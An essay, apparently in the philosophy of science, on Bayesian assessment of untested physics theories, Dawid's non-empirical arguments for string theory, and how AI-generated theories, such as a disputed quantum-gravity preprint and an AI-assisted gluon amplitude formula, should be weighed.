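The theorem holds because both brackets are positive, since having few alternatives makes the theory more likely to be adequate and the search more likely to fail. The proof still works if there might be infinitely many alternatives, unless the reader is certain of that from the start. But the theorem guarantees only that credence goes up, and in this example the likelihood ratio is a modest 1.6.

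A failed search also supports the explanation that the problem is too hard for the people working on it. Dawid and colleagues concede that the failure may support this explanation more than it supports the theory.

In quantum gravity, the difficulty of the problem is also probably not independent of the number of alternatives. The lack of data makes the problem harder, because theorists have fewer hints, and it also allows more theories to fit. If problems with many alternatives tend to be so hard that a search fails 95% of the time, a failed search in the example above would lower credence slightly, from 20% to 19.4%.

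Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s No Alternatives Argument*, questions why credence in a theory should depend on how many rivals it has. Scientists develop theories for reasons rather than picking them at random, and he sees no argument that a theory with a hundred unknown rivals deserves a different credence from one with a million. He thinks the assumption needs either an appeal to the authority of scientists, which is already non-empirical evidence, or a rule that gives every rival the same probability, which is hard to defend for hypotheses nobody has thought of. An empiricist who rejects both has no reason to accept Dawid et al.'s proof.

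He also offers a counterexample with ten equally likely hypotheses, five of which imply some background hypothesis. If scientists rule out one of these five, the background hypothesis becomes less likely. He argues that the other four should therefore fall from 10% to about 9.9%, even though they have one fewer rival. But this counts the same evidence twice. Ruling out one of the ten hypotheses raises each of the others to 11.1%. The background hypothesis falls from 50% to 44.4% only because four hypotheses now imply it instead of five, so its fall is no reason to lower the probability of those four.

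Van Basshuysen's main objection is more serious, and Dawid's best answer to it does not depend on the proof. In a letter printed in Inference's *Non-Empirical But Scientific* (2017), Dawid argues that ordinary experimental confirmation uses the same reasoning. In the late 1990s, two teams measured the brightness of distant exploding stars and concluded that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Nobody doubted the measurements, but physicists spent several years ruling out other explanations before most of them agreed. They had found no convincing alternative, and had to infer from this that none existed. McCoy's *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning* (2021) similarly argues that reasoning by elimination needs a broader kind of evidence to justify it.

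This is a good reason to think that the number of rivals sometimes matters. It does not show that the argument can strongly support a theory on its own, because the two teams also had data that their conclusion explained.

In *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2016) disputes the claim that string theory has no alternatives by pointing to loop quantum gravity, the approach he works on. Its supporters also call their theory the only game in town, because they start from different assumptions. He argues that any theory lacks alternatives under suitable assumptions, and that those assumptions may be wrong. In the example, the possibility of wrong assumptions is one reason why a theory with few alternatives has only an 80% chance of being adequate. No search, however good, could raise credence above 80%.

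The philosopher Kyle Stanford named the general problem in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) as that of unconceived alternatives, which are theories that would explain the available evidence but that nobody has thought of yet. When astronomers began looking for Vulcan, Newton's law of gravity had gone more than 170 years without a lasting rival, and the theory that eventually explained Mercury's orbit did not appear for another half century. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that standard decision theory does not deal with this problem, because it requires a complete list of possibilities from the start. Dawid's model does include a probability for the missing possibilities, but the reader has to supply its value.

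### Explaining more than intended

Physicists sometimes build a theory to solve one problem and then find that it solves others too. Dawid takes this as another sign that the theory has few alternatives. Suppose there are twelve problems, and each can be solved by only one of the possible theories. If there are three possible theories, a theory built for one of the problems will on average solve three or four of the others. If there are 120, it has less than a one in ten chance of solving even one more.

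String theory has successes of this kind. Theorists developed it around 1970 to describe the strong nuclear force, and later realised that it contains a particle with the properties of the graviton. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) compares this sort of argument with the usual reasoning from novel predictions. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a novel prediction agrees with a measurement, whereas an unexpected explanation may solve a purely theoretical problem.

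Dawid himself points out that the argument is weaker if the problems are connected at a deeper level, as they may be, because any theory that solves one would then tend to solve the others. Black-hole entropy may be an example. String theorists have derived the standard formula for some kinds of black hole, and Chandrasekaran also derives it from very different starting points. If most sensible approaches to quantum gravity lead to the same formula, deriving it gives little reason to prefer any one of them.

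Physicists have also pointed to what a theory unexpectedly explains without trying to persuade anyone that the theory was more likely to be true. Ruiz de Olano describes a theory of the strong force that Jun John Sakurai proposed in 1960. Experimenters had plenty of data, but Sakurai could not derive explicit quantitative predictions to compare with them, so he defended his theory by what it unexpectedly explained. He admitted that it had serious theoretical problems and could not be right as it stood, but argued that other physicists should pursue it.

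Dawid replies to this kind of point that the strongest reasons for working on a theory are reasons to think it viable. That is often true, but pursuing a theory doesn't require much confidence in it. Dawid also relies partly on the past success of such arguments, and that record has to include Sakurai's theory, which provided unexpected explanations but was not viable in the form he proposed.

### The record of earlier theories

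In his meta-inductive argument, Dawid uses this record to judge a new theory. Most earlier theories in the same research tradition, which had similar support before anyone tested them, later passed their tests, so the new theory is more likely to pass too. Dawid explains the earlier successes by supposing that those theories had few alternatives, and he expects the same of the new one.

In the worked example, a good record would raise the initial probability that few alternatives exist. If that probability rises from 20% to 50%, credence in the theory starts at 42.5%, and the same failed search raises it to 53%. The record also eases the worry that scientists missed the alternatives because they weren't clever enough, since such scientists would probably not have had a string of successes. The no-alternatives argument also supports the argument from the record, by indicating which earlier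 theories are comparable. For this reason Dawid thinks his arguments can provide significant support only when at least two are used together.

Dawid's meta-inductive argument uses a research tradition's record of success to estimate how many alternatives physicists tend to miss. Critics have called the argument idle because a theory that reproduces the Standard Model's successful predictions already gets credit for them, and should not get credit again for belonging to a successful tradition. They are right that nobody should count the predictions twice, but the ordinary credit does not include an estimate of missed alternatives. *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (Dawid, 2020) also maintains that evidence of this kind discriminates between theories well enough to be a non-trivial sign of viability.

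It is harder to say which theories belong in the record. Particle physicists developed the Standard Model, but also minimal SU(5) and supersymmetry, and their record looks less impressive if all three count. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) makes a related criticism of naturalness, which drew many physicists to supersymmetry. It grants that naturalness has a real track record but denies that this record supports what a meta-inductive argument needs.

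A fair test would need a list of theories that scientists once considered the only option, compiled without regard to how they turned out. The list would include the Higgs mechanism, but also the ether, which most nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves needed. Even a good success rate might not apply to string theory. Dawid acknowledges that string theory is much more difficult and less well understood than the Standard Model, so physicists may be worse at judging what alternatives it has. He relies on string theory's unexpected explanations to show that physicists understand the field well enough, and concludes that the case for string theory needs all three arguments together.

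### How far the arguments can raise credence

Much of the early controversy was about the word "confirmation". The cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk wrote in *Nature* in 2014 to defend the integrity of physics, and critics have objected that Dawid's term makes an untested theory sound established. Rovelli remarks that, by the Bayesian definition, seeing one Chinese person in Piccadilly Circus confirms that most Londoners are Chinese. He distinguishes the preliminary appraisal of a theory, in which scientists have always used non-empirical arguments, from validation, which makes a theory reliable enough for society to use. People trust their lives to Newtonian mechanics, which no sensible person would do with string theory.

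Dawid and Rovelli both think a theory needs experimental support before it is accepted. Dawid writes that no field of science has ever had a case of conclusive non-empirical confirmation, and that only strong empirical testing can be expected to settle a theory in fundamental physics. They disagree about how much credence a theory can have before such testing. Dawid thinks non-empirical arguments can make it fairly high, while Rovelli thinks these arguments are valuable but weak.

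Rovelli cites the string theorist Joe Polchinski, who put the probability that string theory is correct at 98.5%. A reader who starts at 20% would need a combined likelihood ratio of more than 260 to reach that figure. Dawid's three arguments all work by showing that alternatives are few, so together they can't raise credence above what it would be if the reader knew that for certain. To reach 98.5% this way, Polchinski would have to be almost sure both that string theory has no serious rival and that the assumptions excluding its rivals are correct. Loop quantum gravity makes it hard to be that sure of either.

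Rovelli also thinks that string theory's record counts against it. Its supporters once hoped to calculate all the constants of the Standard Model from first principles, and have not done so. He also lists failed predictions, including black holes at CERN, changes to Newton's law of gravity at distances below a millimetre, and supersymmetric particles within the LHC's reach. String theory is flexible enough that these failures do not refute it, but he argues that each one should lower confidence in the theory, and that the missing particles should lower it dramatically.

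The particles' absence at the LHC should lower credence in string theory, but how much depends on how firmly the theory predicted them. Suppose they had a 50% chance of appearing there if string theory is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Their absence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63, which lowers a credence of 50% to 38%. The credence would fall dramatically only if the theory had made the particles almost certain to appear.

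Ellis was mainly worried about the multiverse, the idea that our universe is one of many. Dawid concedes much of the point in a letter to Inference. He writes that physicists expect string theory to be tested eventually, perhaps in the very far future, and that the result will also show whether non-empirical arguments were a good guide. No such check is possible for universes that no one can observe. Ellis replied "Precisely so" and agreed that theorists can build support for a theory before any observations, giving gravitational waves as an example.

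### When a machine looks for alternatives

Until recently, people did nearly all the searching for alternatives. If an AI system can search much more thoroughly, its failure to find one is better evidence than a person's failure. Suppose a thorough machine search would fail only 10% of the time when many alternatives exist, and keep the other numbers in the example the same. A failed search then raises credence from 20% to about 57%, with a likelihood ratio of 5.3. The table also covers the cases where the search succeeds and where the reader thinks the search is equally likely to have been weak or thorough.

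| Search | Chance of failing if many alternatives exist | Credence if it finds none | Credence if it finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 28% | 9% |
| Thorough | 10% | 57% | 7% |
| Equally likely to be weak or thorough | 30% | 37% | 8% |

Most of the advantage disappears when nobody knows how thorough the search was. The search's failure also raises the probability that the search was weak, in this case from 50% to 69%.

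Machines may be good at searching for theories. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that their training data contain many abandoned and forgotten ideas, such as William Clifford's geometric algebra, a nineteenth-century way of calculating with geometric objects. A machine could try old formalisms on open problems far more exhaustively than any person could. The paper also claims that AI does not inherit the mechanisms that keep human scientists attached to a dominant approach. That may be too optimistic, because a model trained on thousands of papers about string theory and only a few about its obscure rivals could easily keep returning to string theory.

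Measurements of how widely models search are less encouraging. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on puzzles with a complete, known list of valid answers. In one kind of puzzle, a model is told which parts of a system change when each part is disturbed in turn, and has to propose a network of causes that would produce those changes. Usually many networks fit. The researchers asked for as many proposals as there were valid answers, then measured how many proposals were valid, how many were distinct, and what share of the full list the model found. As the lists grew longer, the models often kept giving valid answers but repeated themselves more and found a smaller share of the list. The models showed the same pattern on real genetic data, where more than 100 hypotheses fitted the observations.

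Chen and colleagues explain this with a calculation. Suppose that 1,000 hypotheses fit the data, and that each time a model answers, it has a 99.9% chance of giving one of the same ten. On average, it will have produced at most 11 different hypotheses after 1,000 attempts and at most 20 after 10,000. A physicist who asks such a model for a theory a thousand times and keeps getting the same one has not searched thoroughly, even though every answer fits the data.

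The models in this study, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are now more than a year old, and newer ones may search more widely. Changing how the models generated their answers also reduced the problem somewhat. But nobody can list every possible theory of quantum gravity, so a similar test would have to be indirect. For example, researchers could choose older problems for which physicists know several good rival theories, keep those theories out of a system's training data, and count how many it finds.

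If the same system proposes a theory and then searches for alternatives, one of the assumptions behind Dawid's model also becomes doubtful. A blind spot that led the system to a wrong theory could also prevent it from finding the right one. Its failure to find a rival would then be partly due to the blind spot, and would support the theory less than the table suggests. A search by a different system would be better evidence, provided the two do not share blind spots.

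The no-alternatives argument would fail if a machine could easily produce rival theories. In the example, finding even one genuine alternative lowers credence from 20% to between 7% and 9%, and finding many would bring it close to 5%. If a system found ten good rivals to string theory in a month, the most natural explanation for why physicists had not found them in the previous decades would be that the problem was too hard for them, as Dawid and colleagues feared.

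The rivals would have to be genuine, though. Chandrasekaran's theory does not yet qualify as an alternative to string theory in the strict sense, because it covers only empty space and Oppenheim found serious gaps in the argument. A hundred similar preprints from one system may contain a hundred alternatives or none, and experts would need a long time to find out. In the meantime, nobody could claim that string theory has no alternatives, even though no rival would have been proven.

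Untested theories need serious competition more than tested ones do. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) argues that when experiments are scarce, developing many rival theories is the only way to keep a research programme from degenerating. Dawid likewise thinks his account favours work on alternatives, since failing to find any means little unless people have really searched. String theorists who want to strengthen their case could therefore set several AI systems to work on rival theories, then publish how the systems searched and what they found.

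## Internal consistency and agreement with known results

When no experiment can settle the matter, theorists have always checked whether a theory contradicts itself and whether it agrees with what physicists already know. AI-written rivals to string theory would have to pass the same checks. These checks take only time and skill, and they eliminate many bad ideas. A theory deserves less credence for passing them if many wrong theories also pass.

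### What theorists can check

A theory's assumptions must not contradict one another. If two correct derivations from the same assumptions give different answers, at least one assumption must be dropped. In practice, the error is often in a derivation, as it was in the early 1950s, when physicists had derived three incompatible predictions from general relativity for two orbiting stars.

Theorists also check symmetries, which are changes that should make no difference to a theory's predictions. In general relativity, for example, physicists can label the points of spacetime with any coordinates they like. Quantising a theory can break one of its symmetries, and for some symmetries this makes the theory inconsistent. The Standard Model avoids one such problem because the charges of its matter particles cancel. Each family contains two quarks, with charges of 2/3 and −1/3, a neutrino with no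 charge, and a particle like the electron with a charge of −1. Each quark comes in three varieties, so the total is 3 × (2/3 − 1/3) + 0 − 1 = 0. In the 1970s experimenters found a third electron-like particle and a fifth quark, so physicists expected a sixth quark to complete the family, and Fermilab found it in 1995.

The probabilities of all possible outcomes of a process must add up to 100%. Fermi's 1934 theory of beta decay breaks this rule above a few hundred GeV, where it gives certain collisions a probability greater than 100%. Physicists kept using the theory at low energies, where it worked, and took the failure as a sign that something new had to appear below that energy limit. That turned out to be the W boson, which has a mass of about 80 GeV.

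A new theory also has to reproduce the old one wherever the old one works. General relativity gives almost exactly Newton's results for slow objects in weak gravity, and a quantum theory of gravity should give Einstein's equations at low energies.

A finished theory has to pass all these checks, but a promising draft may fail some of them. A strict referee would have rejected both Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom and early quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and electrons. In Bohr's model, electrons circled the nucleus without radiating, which contradicted electromagnetic theory, but the model gave the right colours for the light from hydrogen. Quantum electrodynamics produced infinite answers until the late 1940s, but its value for the magnetism of the electron now agrees with experiment to about one part in a trillion.

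A theory can pass these checks and still be wrong. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a theory of gravity that fitted Einstein's 1905 account of space and time, conserved energy and reduced to Newton's law. Einstein treated it as a serious competitor. It wrongly predicts that gravity does not bend light and that Mercury's orbit shifts backwards by about 7 arcseconds a century instead of forwards by 43, errors that nothing within the theory could have revealed.

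### The null-cone preprint

Chandrasekaran's preprint on quantum gravity reports several results from these types of check. According to Exame, he said in an October talk about another project that when working with AI, he chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges the answers, while AI agents calculate, explore other approaches and review arguments. He added that once a result goes beyond proofs that formal tools can check, a human has to judge whether it is legitimate or relevant.

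The construction starts from an earlier event and a later one. Light spreads out from the first, and other light converges on the second. The region between these two cones of light is a causal diamond. Because spacetime itself fluctuates in this theory, nobody can say in advance where or when anything in the diamond happens. Chandrasekaran therefore builds a clock out of the light rays. Its reading is the distance along a ray, suitably defined, from near the first event to where the two cones meet.

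General relativity restricts the data that anyone can specify on a light cone. He first solves these restrictions classically, then quantises the quantities that remain free. Loop quantum gravity quantises first and imposes the restrictions afterwards, and he notes in his introduction that imposing the last of them is still an open problem.

His first check concerns a pair of gravitons that appears and disappears on a light cone. Quantum theory gives each process an amplitude, a number from which physicists calculate its probability. The usual method expands the amplitude in powers of the strength of gravity, and for this process the expansion gives infinity. Chandrasekaran adds up the intermediate states before expanding anything and gets a finite formula. A much simpler integral, which is not from the preprint, behaves in the same way:

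∫₁^∞ dx / [x(1 + gx)] = ln(1 + 1/g)

If g is 0.01, the original integral is about 4.6. Expanding the integrand in powers of g gives 1/x as the first term, and its integral from 1 to infinity is infinite. The later terms diverge even faster. These infinities come from the expansion, not from the original integral.

A physicist can easily get finite answers by replacing spacetime with a grid, which eliminates all wavelengths shorter than the spacing and the infinities along with them, but the predictions then depend on how the grid is laid out. Getting finite answers that do not depend on the choice of coordinates is much harder, so Oppenheim's objection that the preprint assumes this symmetry is serious. However, an appendix to the preprint argues that its version of general relativity satisfies a set of axioms for such a theory, so the disagreement is presumably about how much that argument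 establishes.

The preprint also claims that a causal diamond of limited size has a finite number of states. In ordinary quantum field theories, even a small region has infinitely many, because it can contain waves of arbitrarily short wavelength. Gravitational waves distort a bundle of light rays and slow the growth of its area, so the rays have to travel further to reach a given area and the clock reading goes up. Limiting the clock reading therefore limits the gravitational radiation in the diamond. In four dimensions, Chandrasekaran combines this limit with the symmetry under changes of coordinates and concludes that the number of states is finite. He compares this with a simplified theory of gravity in two dimensions, where matter does not affect the clock and infinitely many states remain.

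Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out that the existence of states inside the diamond depends on a step that a footnote in the preprint calls heuristic, meaning reasonable but unproven. *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, summarises a stronger objection from a detailed critique, evidently Oppenheim's. According to the critique, the proof that the number of states is finite assumes that a certain sum over those states is finite, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

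That sum also gives the entropy of a black hole, which measures how many microscopic states the black hole could be in while looking the same from outside. The standard formula, due to Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking, is

S = A/4

where A is the area of the black hole's surface in units of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁷⁰ square metres. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, S is about 10⁷⁷. Chandrasekaran recovers the factor of one quarter, though the critique notes that he does so without counting the states directly.

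He also calculates the next term in the formula, which is proportional to the logarithm of A. For the same black hole the logarithm is about 179, so this correction is far too small to measure next to 10⁷⁷. Its coefficient agrees with the value that the string theorist Ashoke Sen obtained by a different method. This is a more demanding check than the factor of one quarter, and Sen pointed out in 2012 that the published value from loop quantum gravity seemed to differ from his. But the coefficient depends only on a theory's massless particles. Any theory that turns into general relativity at low energies should give Sen's value, even if it is wrong about what happens at very short distances.

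Finally, the preprint recovers Einstein's equations with a first quantum correction. This is not very surprising, because Chandrasekaran started from general relativity, but it is still a test, since a theory can lose its classical limit when it is quantised. According to the critique, the test is incomplete because it requires an operator that determines how the system changes with time, and the preprint does not construct this operator in the required form.

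These results are not independent. The argument for a finite number of states uses the symmetry under changes of coordinates, and the entropy calculation needs the sum over states to be finite. If the symmetry failed, both results would be in doubt, so a reader can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios. The preprint also acknowledges that it leaves out matter, so theorists cannot yet check whether the construction would still work with electrons and quarks added.

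### How physicists reacted

OpenAI, Chandrasekaran's employer, also supplied his computing, so it has an interest in the preprint's success. Oppenheim has interests too, since he has a rival theory in which gravity is not quantum and, according to Xataka, works with Claude, which competes with OpenAI's models.

Oppenheim asked Claude to go through the preprint. According to *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?*, a group of Claude agents listed 21 known problems with this approach to quantum gravity. They judged that the preprint solves one minor one, bypasses seven, assumes a solution to six and does not address the other seven. Oppenheim says he did not check every detail of the agents' work. His own objections are better evidence than this tally, because specialists can check them against the preprint without trusting him or Claude.

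Woit was more dismissive, calling the preprint "more OpenAI worthless slop" in a reply to a reader below his blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*. He argued that mathematicians can use a computer-checked proof to know that a long AI-written paper contains something worthwhile, but physicists have no comparable check for theories. He advised waiting for a short paper that clearly explains a new idea. Another reader objected that the preprint is clearly written and explains its ideas in the introduction. Woit answered that thousands of similar papers had come to nothing, and asked why anyone should spend time on this one. Rzeczpospolita also quotes him as calling the preprint a publicity stunt, but in the post he uses that phrase about a different OpenAI manuscript. His comments are about whether the preprint is worth reading, which is a question of pursuit, and they identify no mistake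 in it.

Nirmalya Kajuri thought it was. In his view, the same paper would have drawn less excitement but also milder criticism before AI, and he called it an interesting project that deserves another 400 million tokens. He had already defended supervised AI work when Oppenheim criticised an earlier paper. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, Kajuri wrote that he would have been impressed if a graduate student had come up with the earlier paper's central idea, though he found that the AI had blind spots about the literature.

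Hontas Farmer said that the preprint's findings overlap with many already published ideas. She uses AI in her own research and has helped train models for AI companies, so she has no obvious reason to be hostile to AI. If she is right, some of what looks like a new theory may be a recombination of ideas from papers in the model's training data.

### Accommodation and the risk of overfitting

Physicists already knew every result that the preprint recovers, so its agreement with them is accommodation rather than novel prediction. A theorist who knows the right answer will usually keep working until the theory gives it. If a draft gave an entropy of A/3 instead of A/4, its author would look for a mistake or change an assumption before publishing. Wrong theories of quantum gravity therefore often give A/4 too, so the likelihood ratio for this agreement is closer to 1 than it would be if nobody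 had known the formula.

Loop quantum gravity contains a constant that it does not determine, the Barbero–Immirzi parameter. In the 1990s its supporters derived a black hole entropy proportional to the area of the horizon, but the factor in front depended on this constant, so they chose the value that made the factor one quarter, as in the known formula. The factor of one quarter was therefore no evidence for the theory. The proportionality to area was still some evidence, and so was the later finding that the same value works for several kinds of black hole.

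*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) explains the danger that a flexible theory can fit both the real pattern in measurements and their random errors. Suppose that y really equals x, and that measurements at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 give 0.1, 0.9, 2.1 and 2.9. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers, passes through all four points, while the best straight line misses some of them by 0.12. At x = 5, where the true value is 5, the line gives 4.86 and the cubic gives 0.1.

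Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists. One builds a theory using all the data, while the other uses only part of the data and then successfully predicts the rest. If nobody knows how the two of them worked, the second theory deserves more trust, since an overfitted theory would probably have failed on the remaining data. But this advantage can disappear if the first scientist used a method that guards against overfitting. One such method, due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, scores each type of model as

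score = ln(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − number of adjustable parameters

The cubic has two more adjustable numbers than the line, so it has to fit the data considerably better to get the same score. If the first scientist chose her theory this way, it may even be the better one, because she used more data. Hitchcock and Sober treat a successful prediction mainly as indirect evidence that a theory's author used a good method.

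The philosopher John Worrall has long argued instead that a result's support for a theory depends only on whether the theorist used the result to fix some part of the theory, not on when it became known or what the theorist had in mind. By this standard, Mercury's 43 arcseconds count fully in favour of general relativity, because the theory had nothing Einstein could adjust to fit them.

Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl go further in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013), arguing that the same data can both fix a parameter and support the theory that contains it. Suppose one theory has ten possible settings, of which one fits the data, and its rival has ten settings that all fail. The data identify the right setting of the first theory and also count against the rival. In Bayesian terms, the first theory's flexibility reduces the support it receives, because before the measurement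 the right setting had only a one in ten chance under that theory.

This is a fair correction to the idea that accommodation is worthless, but it is hard to apply to quantum gravity. The formula S = A/4 contains no random error, and a theory may recover it without any adjustable parameters. Theorists instead have flexibility in what they assume, what they solve first and how they turn classical quantities into quantum ones. Chandrasekaran, for instance, builds his states from a particular family of wavefunctions and uses a particular rule for ordering operators. Both choices are common in physics, but nobody knows how to count the alternatives, and readers can't tell from a finished paper which choices were kept because they led to the expected answer. When the method is this hard to inspect, Hitchcock and Sober's argument gives readers good reason to want a novel prediction.

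### What a trained model already knows

Historians can often work out what a human theorist knew, as they have with Einstein and Mercury's orbit. This is harder to do for a language model, because even its developers may not be able to list everything in its training data. In an essay for Science 2.0 published five days before the preprint, Farmer says that if an AI-generated theory matched an existing observation, she would ask whether the observation was in the training data, whether the developers used it to evaluate or improve the model, and how many candidate theories they tried before publishing the one that matched.

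In Chandrasekaran's case the answer to the first question hardly matters, because a result is new to a human and a model working together only if neither had seen it before. Chandrasekaran knew both the entropy formula and Sen's coefficient, and cites Sen. GPT-6 Astra had very probably seen both too, since they have been in the literature for years.

Removing a result from a model's training data is also harder than deleting the paper that announced it, because later papers repeat the result or make assumptions that only make sense if it is true. Even if every statement of S = A/4 were removed, the model would still be trained on thousands of papers that assume it, and the way those papers set up their problems might steer the model towards it.

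A derivation can still be useful evidence when the model has already seen the answer. If every step follows from assumptions that there were good reasons to make anyway, the result supports those assumptions. Knowing the answer is most harmful when a derivation has gaps, because the model can fill them with whatever leads to the expected formula. In *vibe physics*, an account on Anthropic's website of a calculation he supervised, the Harvard physicist Schwartz describes Claude as "fast, indefatigable, and eager to please", but also sloppy enough that he needed his own expertise to judge whether its work was accurate.

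Farmer would be more impressed if an AI company published a numerical prediction with uncertainties before the data existed, and independent experiments then checked it. Nobody can test a theory this way if it has no measurable consequences. A theorist could still use the theory to calculate a purely theoretical quantity that nobody has worked out, publish the answer, and let others calculate it by a different method. Agreement would be good evidence that the derivation is sound, since the theorist had no known answer to aim for. It would be much weaker evidence about nature, because both calculations might start from the same wrong assumption.

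### Ten thousand candidates

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 candidate theories, of which 10 are right. A consistency check passes all 10 and 2% of the rest. About 200 wrong theories therefore pass, so only about 5% of the 210 theories that pass are right.

The check is strong, with a likelihood ratio of 50, but it raises credence in a theory from 0.1% to only 4.8% because right theories were so rare to begin with. For 95% of the theories that pass to be right, the check could pass no more than about one wrong theory in 19,000. No check based on consistency and known results is likely to be that strict, because so many coherent theories agree with existing data.

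The check is still very useful for deciding what to pursue. If a laboratory could test 50 of the original 10,000 candidates, it would have about one chance in 20 of finding a correct one. If it tested 50 of the survivors, it would find two or three correct ones on average. Farmer proposes using AI in much this way. For example, a physicist would suggest a modification of general relativity, and the AI would check whether it is stable, conserves energy, agrees with observations and reduces to established physics where it should. The surviving theories would then be developed into testable models.

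The numbers change when theories become cheap to produce, and much depends on whether the additional theories are as good as the old ones.

| Candidates | Right theories among them | Wrong theories that pass | Survivors | Share of survivors that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 2% | 210 | 4.8% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 2% | 2,098 | 4.8% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 2% | 2,010 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 20% | 2,008 | 0.5% |
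| 100,000 | 10 | 20% | 20,008 | 0.05% |

If a system produces ten times as many theories of the same quality, a theory that passes these checks is just as likely to be right as before, and there are ten times as many right theories to find. This could happen in a field like materials science, where many proposals can be right. It is less likely in fundamental physics, where there may be only a handful of right theories and most additional candidates would be wrong.

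The share of wrong theories that pass can also rise, because AI systems are good at producing work that resembles correct physics. *Theoretical Physics Slop*, another post on Woit's blog, describes an article published in *Physics Letters B* and based on work by GPT-5. Oppenheim took a while to recognise the article as nonsense, and warned of more papers that pass peer review "because they look technically correct". Language models may not help much as referees. Oppenheim recounts in *We are in the era of Science Slop*, on his blog superposer, that none of the models he consulted about an AI-written paper detected that its criteria did not apply to the theories it discussed. Those models are now out of date, and newer ones may do better.

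Repeated revision has the same effect even when the check is good. Schwartz's calculation went through more than 110 drafts and 36 million tokens, and Chandrasekaran used about eleven times as many tokens. Most revisions probably correct real mistakes. But suppose each draft of a wrong theory has an independent 2% chance of passing, and its author keeps revising until one does. After 110 drafts, 89% of wrong theories will have passed. The check's likelihood ratio then falls from 50 to about 1.1, and passing raises credence from 0.1% to only 0.11%. This is an extreme case, because real drafts are not independent, but it shows why readers should want to know how many drafts came before the published one.

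An AI system can also run the checks itself and show people only the theories that pass. Readers would then see only the 210 of the 10,000 candidates that passed, so they would learn nothing new by repeating the same check and would need a different one. Chandrasekaran's preprint cannot yet be counted among the theories that pass, because Oppenheim disputes whether it passes the checks it reports.

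A specialist still has to read the theories that pass these checks. If each takes a week, one person would need about four years to read 210 theories and about 385 years to read 20,008. Woit's policy of waiting for a short paper with a clear new idea is a sensible response to this workload, but he would miss a correct theory if nobody had managed to explain it briefly.

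## What a mathematical proof shows about a physical theory

A proof is stricter than a consistency check because it shows that a conclusion must be true if its premises are. It cannot show that the premises are true of nature. For example, Euclid proved that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and his proof is still valid. But according to general relativity, the angles of a large triangle drawn around the Sun would add up to a slightly different total, because space there does not satisfy Euclid's premises.

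A proof in physics establishes only that a conclusion follows from its premises. Readers still have to judge whether the theorem means what its announcement claims and whether the premises describe nature. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the reasoning is sound, 90% sure that the theorem matches the announcement, and 5% sure of the premises. If these judgements are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 4%. A perfect computer check of the reasoning raises it only to 4.5%. If the premises belong to a well-tested theory and the reader is 99% sure of them, the same check raises the chance from 80% to 89%.

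### A gluon amplitude that should have been zero

Gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, have positive or negative helicity, depending on how they spin relative to their direction of motion. Physicists often assumed that if one gluon has negative helicity and the rest have positive helicity, the amplitude is zero at tree level (in calculations without closed-loop diagrams). Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found an exception.

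Physicists usually show that the amplitude vanishes by counting vectors. Each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector, and to get a single number, the calculation has to multiply each of these vectors by another one or by a momentum. Physicists can choose the polarisation vectors so that the product of any two is zero. Each one must then be multiplied by a momentum, but a tree diagram supplies at most n − 2 momenta for this, so the amplitude is zero.

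This choice of vectors sometimes involves dividing by zero. Physicists split the momentum of a massless particle into two simpler parts. Comparing the first parts for particles i and j gives a number ⟨ij⟩, and comparing the second parts gives a number [ij]. If gluon 1 is the one with negative helicity, the usual choice divides by ⟨1j⟩ for every other gluon j. In the half-collinear regime, ⟨ij⟩ is zero for every pair of gluons but [ij] need not be, so the argument fails.

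Real gluons can't enter this regime, because in our spacetime ⟨ij⟩ and [ij] have the same size and vanish together. It exists only if the momenta are complex numbers or if spacetime has two dimensions of time and two of space (Klein space). Theorists often calculate in such settings to find patterns that are hard to see with ordinary momenta. The textbook result remains correct for generic momenta. A later paper by other physicists, *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026), rederives it for more than three particles and mentions the half-collinear exception.

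People chose the problem and the regime, as Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) points out, and earlier work by Edward Witten and others had suggested where to look. The human authors calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, at which point the expression had 32 terms. They then considered the special case in which gluon 1 decays into all the others. GPT-5.2 Pro, a publicly available OpenAI model, simplified the expressions for this case and proposed a formula for any number of gluons:

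A = ½[s(1,2) + s(2,3)] × ½[s(1,23) + s(3,4)] × … × ½[s(1,23…n−1) + s(n−1,n)]

Here s(i,j) is +1 or −1, whichever is the sign of [ij], and s(1,23) compares gluon 1 with gluons 2 and 3 taken together. Each factor is −1, 0 or 1, so A is too. (A is the part of the amplitude that remains after the authors take out some standard factors.)

A reader can check the case of four gluons by hand. The original expression is ½[s(2,3)s(4,1) + s(1,2)s(3,4)], and the new formula gives ¼[s(1,2) + s(2,3)][s(3,4) + s(4,1)]. Multiplying out shows that they differ by

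¼[s(1,2) − s(2,3)][s(3,4) − s(4,1)]

The difference could be nonzero if the signs were arbitrary, but all the combinations of signs that would make it nonzero are impossible. Some combinations, for instance, would require the other three gluons to lie on the same side of gluon 1, which can't happen because conservation of momentum makes gluon 1's direction a weighted average of theirs.

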